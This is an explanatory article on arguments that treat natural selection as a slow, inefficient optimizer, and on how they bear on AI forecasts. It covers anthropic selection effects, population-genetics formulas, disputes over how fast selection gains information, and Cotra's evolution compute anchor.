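# Natural selection as a slow, inefficient optimizer in AI forecasting and alignment arguments

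## The claim about evolution and the argument it supports

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more or less common in a population depending on how many surviving offspring their carriers leave. Biologists measure success by fitness, the average number of surviving offspring that a gene's or organism's traits lead to, relative to its rivals. Over many generations, selection on small differences in fitness has produced eyes, wings and brains that look designed.

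Writers on artificial intelligence often describe natural selection as an optimization process, meaning one that searches among possibilities and tends to end in ones that score high on some measure, with or without foresight. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, so they treat its history as evidence about how hard intelligence is to make. Many of them add that natural selection is a weak search process and that it mostly selected for things other than intelligence. If so, people who set out to build intelligence should need far less search than evolution did. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the first claim, that natural selection is a weak search process, in 2007. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the second in 2012, and Ajeya Cotra used both in a 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the world.

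### Search without foresight

Mutations, the copying errors that supply new gene variants, arise without regard to what an organism needs. Selection is not random, because variants that cause their bearers to reproduce more tend to spread. Yudkowsky (2007), in *An Alien God*, illustrates the limits of this process with the human retina. Its light-sensitive cells sit at the back, and the nerves emerge from the front and pass back through it, which leaves a blind spot. In some other animals, the nerves emerge from the back. An engineer could turn the human cells and reroute the nerves at the same time, but no single mutation could do both. A mutation that only turned the cells would leave its bearer blind, so selection would remove it even if the finished design would have been better.

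Speaking of evolution as one process is also a little misleading. Yudkowsky counts as many "evolutions" as there are reproducing populations. Genes that help foxes catch rabbits spread among foxes while genes that help rabbits escape spread among rabbits, so much of the selection in each population cancels the results of selection in the other. One population's adaptations also aren't passed on to the others. Yudkowsky (2007) points out in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* that foxes gain nothing if snakes evolve a better venom.

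### Two claims, and a third thing that is neither

Two different claims hide in the statement that evolution was inefficient.

Claim (a) is that selection is a slow and wasteful search. A useful gene spreads only because its bearers leave more offspring, and a second gene that depends on the first gives little advantage until the first is common. Yudkowsky supports this with formulas from population genetics and contrasts selection with a programmer who designs a mechanism of a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, add that organisms keep producing mutations that have always been lethal, and that selection does not exploit the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.

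Claim (b) is that most selection was for things other than intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of the molecules that supply cells with energy. Developing these may have taken a large share of all past selection, but a computer running on mains electricity does not need them. They also mention the ongoing contest between immune systems and parasites. Selection may not favour intelligence even where it helps an animal, because a better brain uses more energy and delays maturity, and an animal likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning.

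Either claim could be true without the other. If a laboratory bred animals purely for problem-solving, (b) would no longer apply, but (a) would apply almost as much as before, because progress would still depend on lucky mutations and take generations. Evidence about how fast genes spread bears on (a), while (b) depends on what selection acted on over the history of life.

Both claims are about the resources needed to find a design, not the quality of the design. A poor search can produce an excellent design if it runs for long enough, so "selection searches badly" does not imply "brains are bad designs". In the same post that calls evolutions stupid, Yudkowsky observed that people could not build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. Nervous systems may be another example. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, wrote that wherever biologists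 had worked out part of a wiring diagram, they found the neurons in efficient and clever arrangements, as one would expect when every superfluous cell uses energy.

### From blind evolution to human engineers

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, made an early connection between evolution and AI in a 1976 essay. He observed that intelligent animals are found on branches of the tree of life that separated long ago, with octopuses on one and birds and mammals on another. Several examples, he wrote, should give "great confidence" that people can also produce intelligence, in about the time other technologies have taken. He compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before anyone built an aeroplane. He argued more generally that biology and technology both have to search through combinations of parts, so if nature has made a thing, designing an equally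 good one cannot be impossibly hard.

That principle yields no date, so Moravec based his on hardware. He estimated that computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at the things people do naturally, and that ten years could close the gap. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, doubted that the field's existing ideas would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. He wrote this in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a response to a related paper. They disagreed about whether engineers mainly lacked computing power or ideas, and one can accept everything Moravec wrote about octopuses and still side with McCarthy.

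In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) states the argument as two premises and a conclusion: evolution produced human-level intelligence; if evolution could do that, then we can produce AI before long; so, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. "Before long" means within centuries, and defeaters are things like disasters or a decision not to go ahead. He supports the second premise by arguing that evolution worked without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should be able to do the job much faster. He also lists ways to resist the argument, including that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck.

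An achievement is evidence of how hard a task is only if we know something about who achieved it. If a beginner solves a chess problem, it is probably not very hard, but if a grandmaster solves it, it may be. Similarly, the worse natural selection is at searching, the less its success suggests that finding intelligence requires a good searcher. In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman calls evolution an upper bound on difficulty, and expects the difficulty for humans to be well below that bound if intelligent search is much faster.

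A rough formula shows where each claim enters. Let E be the total search that evolution performed on the way to human intelligence, f the fraction of it that bore on intelligence, and g the progress engineers get from a unit of search compared with selection. Engineers then need about

E × f / g.

Claim (a) means that g is large and claim (b) means that f is small. Both lower the figure, but not necessarily by enough. Evolution had vast populations and very many generations, while engineers have less time and fewer resources, as Shulman concedes in the slides. The speed-up may also vary from problem to problem. Nuclear fission was easy for twentieth-century physicists and seems almost impossible to reach by mutation, but that does not show that engineers have a similar advantage over evolution when it comes to brains.

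### Shulman and Bostrom's two versions

Shulman and Bostrom noticed that the argument can run in two ways, depending on whether engineers are to copy evolution's method or merely take heart from its success. They call the second of these the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
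3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers to build a machine of human-level intelligence.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

The conclusion is that they will. Shulman and Bostrom regard the first premise as well established and grant the fourth. They warn that the third needs support from outside the argument, namely some reason to think that engineers are good at finding new solutions. But someone optimistic enough about engineers would expect them to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution, and so would not need the evolutionary evidence. The argument matters most to people who think engineers are somewhat better than selection and want to know whether that is enough.

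The other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, keeps the first two premises and replaces the rest. Evolutionary algorithms are programs that generate variants of a design, keep the better ones and vary those again. The new premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much optimization as natural selection carried out in our ancestry. If so, people could get comparable results by repeating the process, without understanding intelligence. In this version, (a) and (b) are no longer just encouraging, because they affect the estimate of how much computation is needed. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that, without any savings, the computation required would be out of reach even after another century of growth in computing power, so the argument depends on how large the savings are.

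Both versions rest on the second premise, and it is less innocent than it looks.

### The luck that nobody could fail to have

Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses about how easily intelligence evolves. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs for intelligence are so rare, and so hard to reach by small steps, that only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces a species like ours. Under Non-hard Intelligence, brains can improve by small steps, and most planets with life produce such a species. Under either hypothesis, every species that can ask how easily intelligence evolves will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

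Shulman's slides use sonar as an example. The fact that bats have sonar is good evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, we would not expect to find it on Earth. The same reasoning is suspect for intelligence, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence had not evolved.

This is a serious problem for the second premise. E × f / g is a fair estimate only if a planet like Earth usually succeeds. If the chance of success is p, an engineer who copied evolution might have to repeat the whole run about 1/p times, and if p were 1 in 10^1000, no plausible value of f or g would make up for that. The premise is no safer if selection is a weak optimizer. A weak search that succeeded had either an easy problem or a great deal of luck, and although we would ordinarily dismiss luck as improbable, we cannot dismiss it so quickly here.

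### Two ways of reasoning about being here

How much of the argument is left depends on an unsettled philosophical question about what you should conclude from the fact that you exist and observe what you do. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main answers with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that your room is one of the first ten, and you are asked how the coin landed.

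Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers who actually exist in some suitable class. Before you learn your room number, you think heads and tails are equally likely. You would certainly be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but would have only a 1 in 100 chance of being there if it landed tails, so learning that you are in one of those rooms moves you to odds of 100 to 1 for heads. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also counts as evidence for hypotheses with more observers, so you start at 100 to 1 for tails, and learning your room number brings you back to even odds.

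Self-sampling and self-indication give very different answers when applied to evolution. For someone who uses self-sampling and compares humans with other evolved intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because all such beings evolved, whether or not that took luck. Self-indication favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000, because that world holds so many more observers like us. Opposing evidence of a trillion trillion to one would barely weaken that conclusion. Our late arrival and the absence of visible aliens shift it somewhat towards intelligence being moderately hard to evolve, but nowhere near as hard as in the hard scenario.

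Shulman and Bostrom allow that it may seem objectionable to reach such a strong conclusion about biology nearly independently of the evidence. They also note that self-indication has other strange results. For example, anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like them must become certain that it exists. A reader who rejects self-indication for these reasons has to turn to the fossil record instead.

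### What crows and octopuses can show

Under self-sampling, the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own line, so clever animals in other lines are evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, but octopuses have large nervous systems and good memories, and make some use of tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, are at least as striking. One named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Such convergent evolution, in which different lines separately develop similar traits, counts against the idea that getting from a worm's nervous system to memory and tool use took extraordinary luck.

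These animals do not show that every step towards human intelligence was likely. All of them inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and nervous systems of that kind evolved only once, so that step may have been lucky. The luck could also have been some obscure feature of the ancestor that made its brain easy to extend. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but always with the same family of proteins, which the shared ancestor already had. A crow's brain might also work on principles that do not scale up, much as a chess program's do not extend to other tasks. No second species has reached the human level, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it appears, since the first species to develop technology may wipe out or crowd out its competitors, as humans have done with the other hominids.

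The timing of evolution gives further evidence about how many improbable steps led to humans. If someone must pick five locks in an hour by trial and error, and we hear only of successes, locks that would normally take one hour, a hundred hours or a million years will all seem to have taken about the same time. The time left over at the end will be similar too. Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. With seven such "hard steps" on the way to humans, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours, so there were probably not many more than seven. The same model implies that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Timing cannot tell us how hard each step was, because steps of very different difficulty would seem to take about the same time, as the locks do.

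In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter had drawn a gloomier conclusion from the same timing. Humans arrived so late in Earth's habitable life, he argued, that intelligence must usually take far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests another explanation for the delay. Perhaps there were no hard steps, and each stage had to wait until the planet's surface became fit for it. That would support the second premise considerably. But Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the older model, and Robin Hanson still thinks that roughly three to nine hard steps fit the record reasonably well, as he writes in *Life Without Hard Steps?*.

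Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection can be "wholly or moderately defused". It is more or less wholly defused for those who accept self-indication, and moderately defused for those who rely on self-sampling and the biological evidence. "Moderately" seems right for the second group, since the remaining possibilities include that the first nervous system evolved by luck and that there was a single hard step near the end. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to self-indication and accepts the octopus evidence, but he was still cautious. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to critics, gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rests his main case for AI on the possibility of emulating a human brain.

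## How slowly selection works according to population genetics

Population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene variants spread, quantifies claim (a), that selection is a slow and wasteful search. Yudkowsky used two of its standard formulas in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, posted on 3 November 2007. The next day he tried to calculate how much useful information a genome can hold, but the calculation failed.

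### The fate of one new gene

Both formulas use the selection coefficient s, the proportional advantage of a gene variant. If s = 0.03, carriers leave 3% more offspring on average than non-carriers. A variant reaches fixation when it has spread to the whole population. In a population of size N, this takes on average about

generations to fixation = 2 ln(N) / s.

In a population of N, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers of a new variant starts at about 1 to N and must reach about N to 1 for the variant to take over. Each generation multiplies the ratio by 1 + s, where s is the variant's fitness advantage, so this takes about ln(N²)/s generations. A variant with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations in a population of 100,000. In a population five times as large, it takes only about 875, because the time grows with the logarithm of population size. Cutting the advantage to 1% would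 triple the time.

Most beneficial mutations never get that far. A new mutation starts in one individual, who may die young or leave no offspring for reasons that have nothing to do with the gene. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out in the 1920s that the chance of escaping this early loss is about

probability of fixation = 2s.

Yudkowsky states this without its conditions, which are that s is small and that N is large compared with 1/s. The geneticist Motoo Kimura later derived a fuller formula. For a species with two copies of each gene, constant population size and random mating, it is

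(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

With s = 0.03 and a large population, this formula gives 5.8%, so 2s is a good approximation. With s = 0.5, it gives 63%, whereas 2s would give 100%. The approximation also fails when selection is so weak that luck outweighs it. In a population of 1,000, a mutation with s = 0.00001 has about a 0.05% chance of success, almost exactly the same as a mutation with no effect.

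Together, the two formulas show roughly how long a beneficial mutation takes to appear and spread. In a population of 1,000,000 with a copying error rate of 10^-8 per DNA base (one letter of the genetic code) per generation, an error at one particular base turns up about once in 100 generations. If the error gives a 3% advantage, which Yudkowsky considers large for a mutation, it has a 6% chance of spreading each time, so the population waits about 1,700 generations on average for an occurrence that succeeds. That one then takes about 920 generations to spread. The total is around 2,600 generations, or 65,000 years for a species with a 25-year generation.

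Population size strongly affects how the wait compares with the time a mutation takes to spread. With 100 million individuals, the wait falls to about 17 generations and the spread takes about 1,200. With 10,000 individuals, the wait is nearly 170,000 generations and the spread takes about 600. The wait is also shorter if many different mutations would have the same effect, which is often the case.

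### Parts that depend on each other

In Yudkowsky's example of dependent genes, gene A is useful by itself, while gene B gives a 5% advantage only to individuals who have A. When 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and a new copy of B has a 0.1% chance of fixation. Once everyone has A, the chance is 10%. B is therefore unlikely to become fixed until A has finished spreading, which takes perhaps a thousand generations. An improved version of A that relies on B is in turn unlikely to become fixed until B has spread. Yudkowsky estimates that a new complex adaptation takes several million years.

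A programmer can design a part to work with another that doesn't exist yet, change several parts together, and find a fault from a single failed test. Yudkowsky admits that he can't fully explain how people do this. Some readers of the post pointed out that blind trial and error may still be worth using if each trial takes little time and effort, or if the designers don't understand the system well enough to reason about it. The second point matters for AI because programmers understand their own code far better than anyone understands brains. Using an afternoon of programming as the comparison therefore probably overstates how well engineers would do at building intelligence.

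### Many genes at once

The formulas give the time one change takes, but not how many changes a population can make in that time. That number can be large because selection acts on many variants at once. If a thousand variants are useful independently of one another, they can all spread during the same thousand generations.

Sex can speed up selection. Without it, a 3% improvement in one individual and a 2% improvement in another compete, because no descendant can inherit both. Recombination, the shuffling of genes from different individuals, can combine them in a descendant with an advantage of about 5%. Even an occasional exchange of genes can matter. *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations* models bacteria that pick up gene variants from their surroundings, and finds that this can make fitness rise much faster.

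Selection can be fast when useful variants are already common. A variant with a 3% advantage goes from 10% of the population to 90% in about 150 generations. The population doesn't have to wait for the mutation to arise, and the variant is unlikely to be lost early. If hundreds of genes affect a trait, small shifts in the frequencies of their variants can change the trait a great deal before any variant reaches fixation, and animal breeders rely on this. The slow figures apply best to new mutations, especially chains of mutations in which each depends on the one before.

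A limit on the total effect of all this parallel selection would therefore be more informative than the speed of any one gene.

### The 25-megabyte bound

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) tried to derive such a limit from the damage that copying errors do. He started from a rule that biologists sometimes shorten to "one mutation, one death". In a stable population, selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as copying errors introduce them. A mutation that kills every carrier disappears after one death, while one that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 individuals before it causes a death. On average, then, each harmful mutation causes one death however mild it is, and preserving an unimportant gene takes as much selection as preserving an important one.

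According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), Haldane showed that the number of deaths needed to fix a beneficial variant does not depend on how strong selection is, and Kimura equated this number with the information that the population gains.

Bits measure how much selection is available, and each bit rules out half of the possibilities. If two parents have 16 children and two survive to reproduce, selection has picked one in eight, which is three bits. Yudkowsky took about one bit per generation as a reasonable figure for mammals, which corresponds to four children with two survivors. All the genes under selection in the whole population have to share this one bit.

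With an error rate of 10^-8 per base, a genome with 10^8 meaningful bases suffers about one harmful error each time it is copied. Yudkowsky argued that one bit of selection could only just keep up with this. Each base holds two bits, so the meaningful part of human DNA would fit into at most 25 megabytes. The full genome has about 3 billion bases, so roughly 97% of it would have to be junk. He also inferred that animals had reached their limit long ago, and that for most of the past 600 million years evolution had been replacing old complexity with new instead of adding to the total.

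In the discussion under the post, he applied the bound to the brain, whose core learning algorithms would also have to fit into 25 megabytes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought that, if the argument held, it would support concluding either that computers could surpass billions of years of evolution more easily than one might expect, or that 25 megabytes is enough for nearly anything.

### Why the simulation disagreed

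Yudkowsky checked his reasoning with a short program in which individuals mate at random, each pair has four children, and the fitter half of the children survive. His argument implied that with a mutation rate of 0.1 per base, the population could maintain about 10 bits of useful information, but it maintained about 20.

Wei Dai, a programmer who had joined the discussion, rewrote the simulation to run faster and tried a range of mutation rates on a population of 1,000 with 1,000-bit genomes. The information that the population could support grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate quadrupled it. Under the original argument, it would only have doubled. At a mutation rate of 0.005, the simulated population kept 947 of its 1,000 bits, compared with a limit of about 200 under the original argument.

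Yudkowsky mistakenly assumed that each death removes only one mutation. Suppose the average genome carries M harmful mutations. Random mating keeps shuffling them, so some individuals inherit more than others, with a standard deviation of about √M. The less fit half of the population carries more mutations than the fitter half, and if that half dies, the average falls by about 0.8√M. With M = 100, selection can cancel about eight new mutations per genome in every generation, using the same number of deaths that Yudkowsky thought would cancel one.

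The inverse square follows in a few lines. Let L be the number of meaningful bases and u the error rate per base. Copying adds uL mutations per genome per generation and selection removes about 0.8√M, so the population is in balance when

uL ≈ 0.8√M.

Suppose the species can tolerate errors in some fixed fraction c of its meaningful bases, so that M = cL. Substituting this and solving for L gives

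L ≈ 0.64c / u².

For u = 10^-8, this is far larger than the human genome, so the argument gives no reason to think that most human DNA is junk.

The inverse-square result depends on the shuffling. When another reader removed sex from the program, the population maintained about 6 bits at a mutation rate of 0.1, 12 or 13 at 0.05, and 27 at 0.025, close to the simple inverse relationship Yudkowsky had expected. The derivation also assumes that selection removes exactly the less fit half and that every mutation does equal harm. Real selection is less regular, so the inverse square shows what is possible under favourable conditions.

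Yudkowsky added a warning and an addendum to the post. He withdrew the 25-megabyte figure, writing that "only the math I tried to calculate myself should be regarded as having failed". He kept the view that species gain roughly one bit per generation in practice, since nobody sees them gaining thousands of bits. He also saw no reason to believe a dog is more complex than a dinosaur. He advised readers to cite the discovery that humans have fewer than 25,000 protein-coding genes, and the biologist George Williams, who argued in 1966 that evolution had long since stopped accumulating complexity.

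The part he kept is weaker than it may look, because a small number of genes is compatible with the bound but equally compatible with a much higher one that humans come nowhere near. Wei Dai suggested that species may gain information slowly because beneficial mutations are rare. If so, the observed pace is little evidence of the most that selection can do. The failure does not affect the two formulas of 3 November, which do not depend on any of this.

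### One bit per generation or ten thousand

Yudkowsky had encountered an existing scientific dispute. In 1995 Robert Worden published a proof, which he later conceded was not rigorous, that a species can gain only about log2(n/2) bits per generation in the long run, where n is the average number of offspring per pair. The limit is about one bit for four offspring and three bits for 16. Worden counted information in the phenotype, the observable traits of organisms. If half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and selection makes all of them blue, the species has gained one bit. He held that the limit applied whether or not a species reproduces sexually.

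The physicist David MacKay disagreed in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles in each generation and then loses its less fit half. Without recombination it gains about one bit per generation, but with recombination it gains about √G, for the same reason that √M appeared above. For a genome of 10^8 bits, this is about 10,000 bits per generation.

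Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, replied that MacKay's model is too unrealistic to apply to any living species. He objected that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting, and that fitness is not a sum. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails, and an eye or a brain needs many parts to fit together. For such systems fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. His example was a new sense organ that requires 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. Forty bits are very unlikely to come together by chance, so he split the process into ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. Each stage needs about 130 generations to reach half the population, so the organ takes about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

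Worden's objection is right for broken enzymes but applies less widely than he claims. MacKay's model depends only on how individuals rank in fitness. If each good gene multiplies fitness by 1.01, the individuals with the most good genes still rank highest, as they would if each gene added a fixed amount. The objection applies only when the value of one gene depends strongly on which others are present. The ten-stage example assumes this dependence, because each stage must follow the one before it. Ten independent improvements could spread at the same time.

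When interactions between bases are very strong, selection can achieve little. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe a standard model in which changing any base alters the effect of every other. A population that starts from a random genome of 5 million bases gets stuck after about 17 beneficial mutations, because every further single change reduces fitness. Selection then preserves every base, although nearly all of them are still random. Counting the preserved bases as information would credit selection with 10 million bits that it did not produce. Without interactions, the population eventually reaches the best possible genome. Real organisms lie somewhere between these extremes.

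### Exact genes and diffuse ones

In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, Chris Watkins imagines a geneticist, Alice, who can send a message from her prison cell only by selectively breeding fruit flies and releasing them. Bob, who is outside, catches a single fly and reads its genome. The length of the longest message Alice can reliably send measures how much information selection can put into each member of a species. Watkins calculated this length for populations in which selection and mutation are in balance.

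If Alice needs every base to be exactly right, she can control only about 1/u bases. With sex, she can instead spread her message over a very long genome, so that each base is only slightly more likely than chance to be the one she wants. The message can then be as long as about 1/u² bits, provided the population is larger than about 1/(4u). Without sex, the limit is about 1/u times the logarithm of the population size.

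This largely reconciles the earlier results. The old 1/u limit still applies to genes in which an error kills the organism. Other traits may depend on very many genes with small effects, so that errors in some of them do little harm, and the higher limit applies to those traits. Watkins did not know whether evolution tends to produce such diffuse codes or whether they would be stable.

The most general result so far comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They define information by comparing the populations that would be likely to evolve under selection with those that would be likely to evolve by chance alone. If selection reliably fixes n particular bases, for example, it has produced 2n bits. They then prove that the gain per generation is at most

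k × N × C,

where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies, and k is 1 without sex and 2 when selection acts on both parents. Allowing only half of the population to reproduce gives C = 1 bit. The early limits were equivalent to C alone, so the new one is higher by a factor of at least N.

A population gets near this limit only if selection on each gene is weak. A breeder can force a new variant to fixation in one generation by letting only its carriers reproduce, but this gains one bit per unit of cost. The variant would almost never spread that fast by chance, so most of the selection goes into speeding its spread rather than making it more likely to reach fixation. Weak selection slightly raises a variant's chance of reaching fixation over many generations and can gain up to N bits per unit of cost. Kimura and Worden derived much stricter limits because they left chance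 out of their models.

In one simulation, Hledík and colleagues followed 40 individuals with 1,000 genes of equal effect. Selection barely influenced any single gene, maintaining about 0.09 bits in each, but together the genes held 88 bits with very little selection. By the same mathematics, an ancestral human population of about 10,000 could in theory have gained information equal to a tenth of the genome's capacity in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this probably did not happen, since some selection was strong and some of it probably reversed earlier gains. They also give no general limit on how much information a species can maintain, which Yudkowsky had tried to calculate.

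So selection can exceed one bit per generation, although that may be a fair description of its usual pace. MacKay's √G rate holds where genes contribute to fitness more or less independently. Nothing in the dispute refutes the long delays for chains of dependent genes, which are the best support for claim (a) from population genetics.

### Bits and brains

Worden, unusually, applied his limit to intelligence. Animals with complex brains have existed for more than 500 million years, or roughly 100 million generations. If a species gains at most one bit per generation and, for illustration, a tenth of that goes into the nervous system, an animal's brain design can contain at most about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Most of the increase in human brain size happened in the past 2 million years, so Worden concludes that at most a few percent of the human brain's design is new, and that human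 brains are mainly larger versions of other primates' brains.

The calculation supports its conclusion much less strongly if one bit per generation is not a true limit. The conclusion may still be right, since 2 million years is a short time for evolution to redesign a brain. If so, a small amount of new information accompanied a very large change in what the animal could do, which makes bits a poor guide to progress in intelligence. None of the measures in this dispute distinguishes information that affects eye colour from information that affects the wiring of the cortex.

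We also can't infer from a design's length how much search it takes to find. A 40-bit password fits into five bytes, but guessing it may take a trillion attempts.

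## How much computation evolution used and how much went into intelligence

Forecasts based on evolution use an estimate of how much computation a computer would need to reproduce evolution. This is E in the formula E × f / g, where f is the share of the search that bore on intelligence and g is the engineers' advantage. Both f and g need separate estimates. The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, while FLOP/s means operations per second.

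### Counting neurons

In an evolutionary algorithm, testing candidates usually takes far more computation than generating them. Testing intelligence probably means letting a simulated brain develop, learn and act, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of organisms. They gave each of the world's 10^19 insects the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 neurons, which they multiplied by ten to account for all other animals, for a total of 10^25.

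The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail matters, and nobody knows how much does. Shulman and Bostrom considered several levels and imagined a computer that replays a billion years of evolution in one year. Multiplying their inputs gives roughly the following:

| Level of detail | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year replay (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons modelled together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
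| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Each neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range of speeds as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top matches their inputs, but the bottom is a thousand times too low and should be 10^34. Their comment on hardware also fits 10^34 better. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they put progress at a factor of ten every 6.7 years, so a century would bring computers to about 10^31. They wrote that a century would not close the gap, but it would just about do so if the target were 10^31 rather than 10^34.

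The total in the last column is better for comparisons because it doesn't depend on how long the replay takes. A ten-year replay would need a tenth of the speed of a one-year replay but the same number of operations.

### How little of it was selection for intelligence

Counting only nervous systems leaves out most of life, because the world has about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells, some 500 billion times the number of insects. Shulman and Bostrom mention one dissenter, Eric Baum, who argued that some progress relevant to AI came before neurons, in how the genome is organised.

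Much of the selection on animals with brains was also for traits other than intelligence. Brains use a lot of energy, many animals die before learning benefits them, and immune systems must keep up with parasites. Shulman and Bostrom add that weak selection for intelligence delays any trait that builds on it. Suppose a mutation for better learning gives a 3% advantage, but the extra food and slower growth it requires reduce that to 1%. By the formulas in the previous section, the mutation is then a third as likely to survive its early generations and takes three times as long to spread, which delays any later improvement that depends on it.

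Selection can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves although a much better one exists. An engineer running an evolutionary algorithm could notice this and let worse variants survive for a while, or set a series of tests that get harder in small steps. The engineer could also avoid mutations that have always been lethal. These methods save computation by improving the search, so they belong to g, while the disadvantages of brains and the contest with parasites belong to f.

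Shulman and Bostrom thought the combined saving would be many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they found no basis for estimating how many. They wrote that it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Applied to the totals above, a saving of 25 orders could leave as little as 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which a single modern AI chip can perform in about a minute. A saving of five orders could leave as much as 4 × 10^46 FLOP. The uncertainty about the saving is larger than the uncertainty about evolution's total.

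### Cotra's evolution anchor

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) made the same kind of estimate for a different purpose, which was to work out how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. One of the biological quantities she thought might indicate the answer is the evolution anchor, the computation that all animal brains performed from the first neurons to modern humans.

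She multiplied three numbers:

- **Time.** Nervous systems go back about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
- **Animals.** The world holds between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. She took 10^21 as the average population and a nematode as the average ancestor.
- **Computation per animal.** She assumed 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm. One well-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons.

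The product is 10^41 FLOP. Counting larger brains would not change it much. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each would add 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25 FLOP/s, and for most of the past there were far fewer people or none. Cotra called these rough guesses and expected that more research could easily improve them.

Her figure is close to the lowest total in the table above because both assume about 10^25 FLOP/s for the whole animal kingdom. The agreement is partly luck, since Shulman and Bostrom reach that rate only by assuming 1 FLOP/s per neuron, while Cotra's figure for the human brain works out at about 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Even with Shulman and Bostrom's model of very simple neurons, evolution's total would be about 3,000 times 10^41.

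The estimate also depends on whose brains are counted. Cotra writes of "our ancestors", but 10^21 is an estimate for all the nematodes alive today, and one population's adaptations do not pass to another. Almost all of this computation took place in lines that contributed no genes to humans. Counting it makes sense if animal evolution was a large number of searches, one of which reached human intelligence, because the computation used by a search includes the failed attempts. An engineer who could tell early which attempts were promising would avoid most of that computation.

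### The weight she gave it

Cotra combined six hypotheses about the computation required. Three concern neural networks about as powerful as a human brain and differ in how much experience a network needs before it gets useful feedback on its performance.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: based on what one human brain computes while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
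| Neural network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome: as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback within minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback within hours to years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

Cotra gives the evolution anchor a 10% weight as a guess at the actual requirement, and also uses it as a soft upper bound, which the requirement is probably below but could exceed. She thought there was about a 90% chance that the evolution hypothesis or one requiring less computation would work, given the algorithms of 2020 and a few years of effort. She considered 75% defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50% or less. The evolution hypothesis covers a range of values, about half of them above 10^41 FLOP, so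 her probability that 10^41 FLOP would be enough is somewhat lower, at 85% or less.

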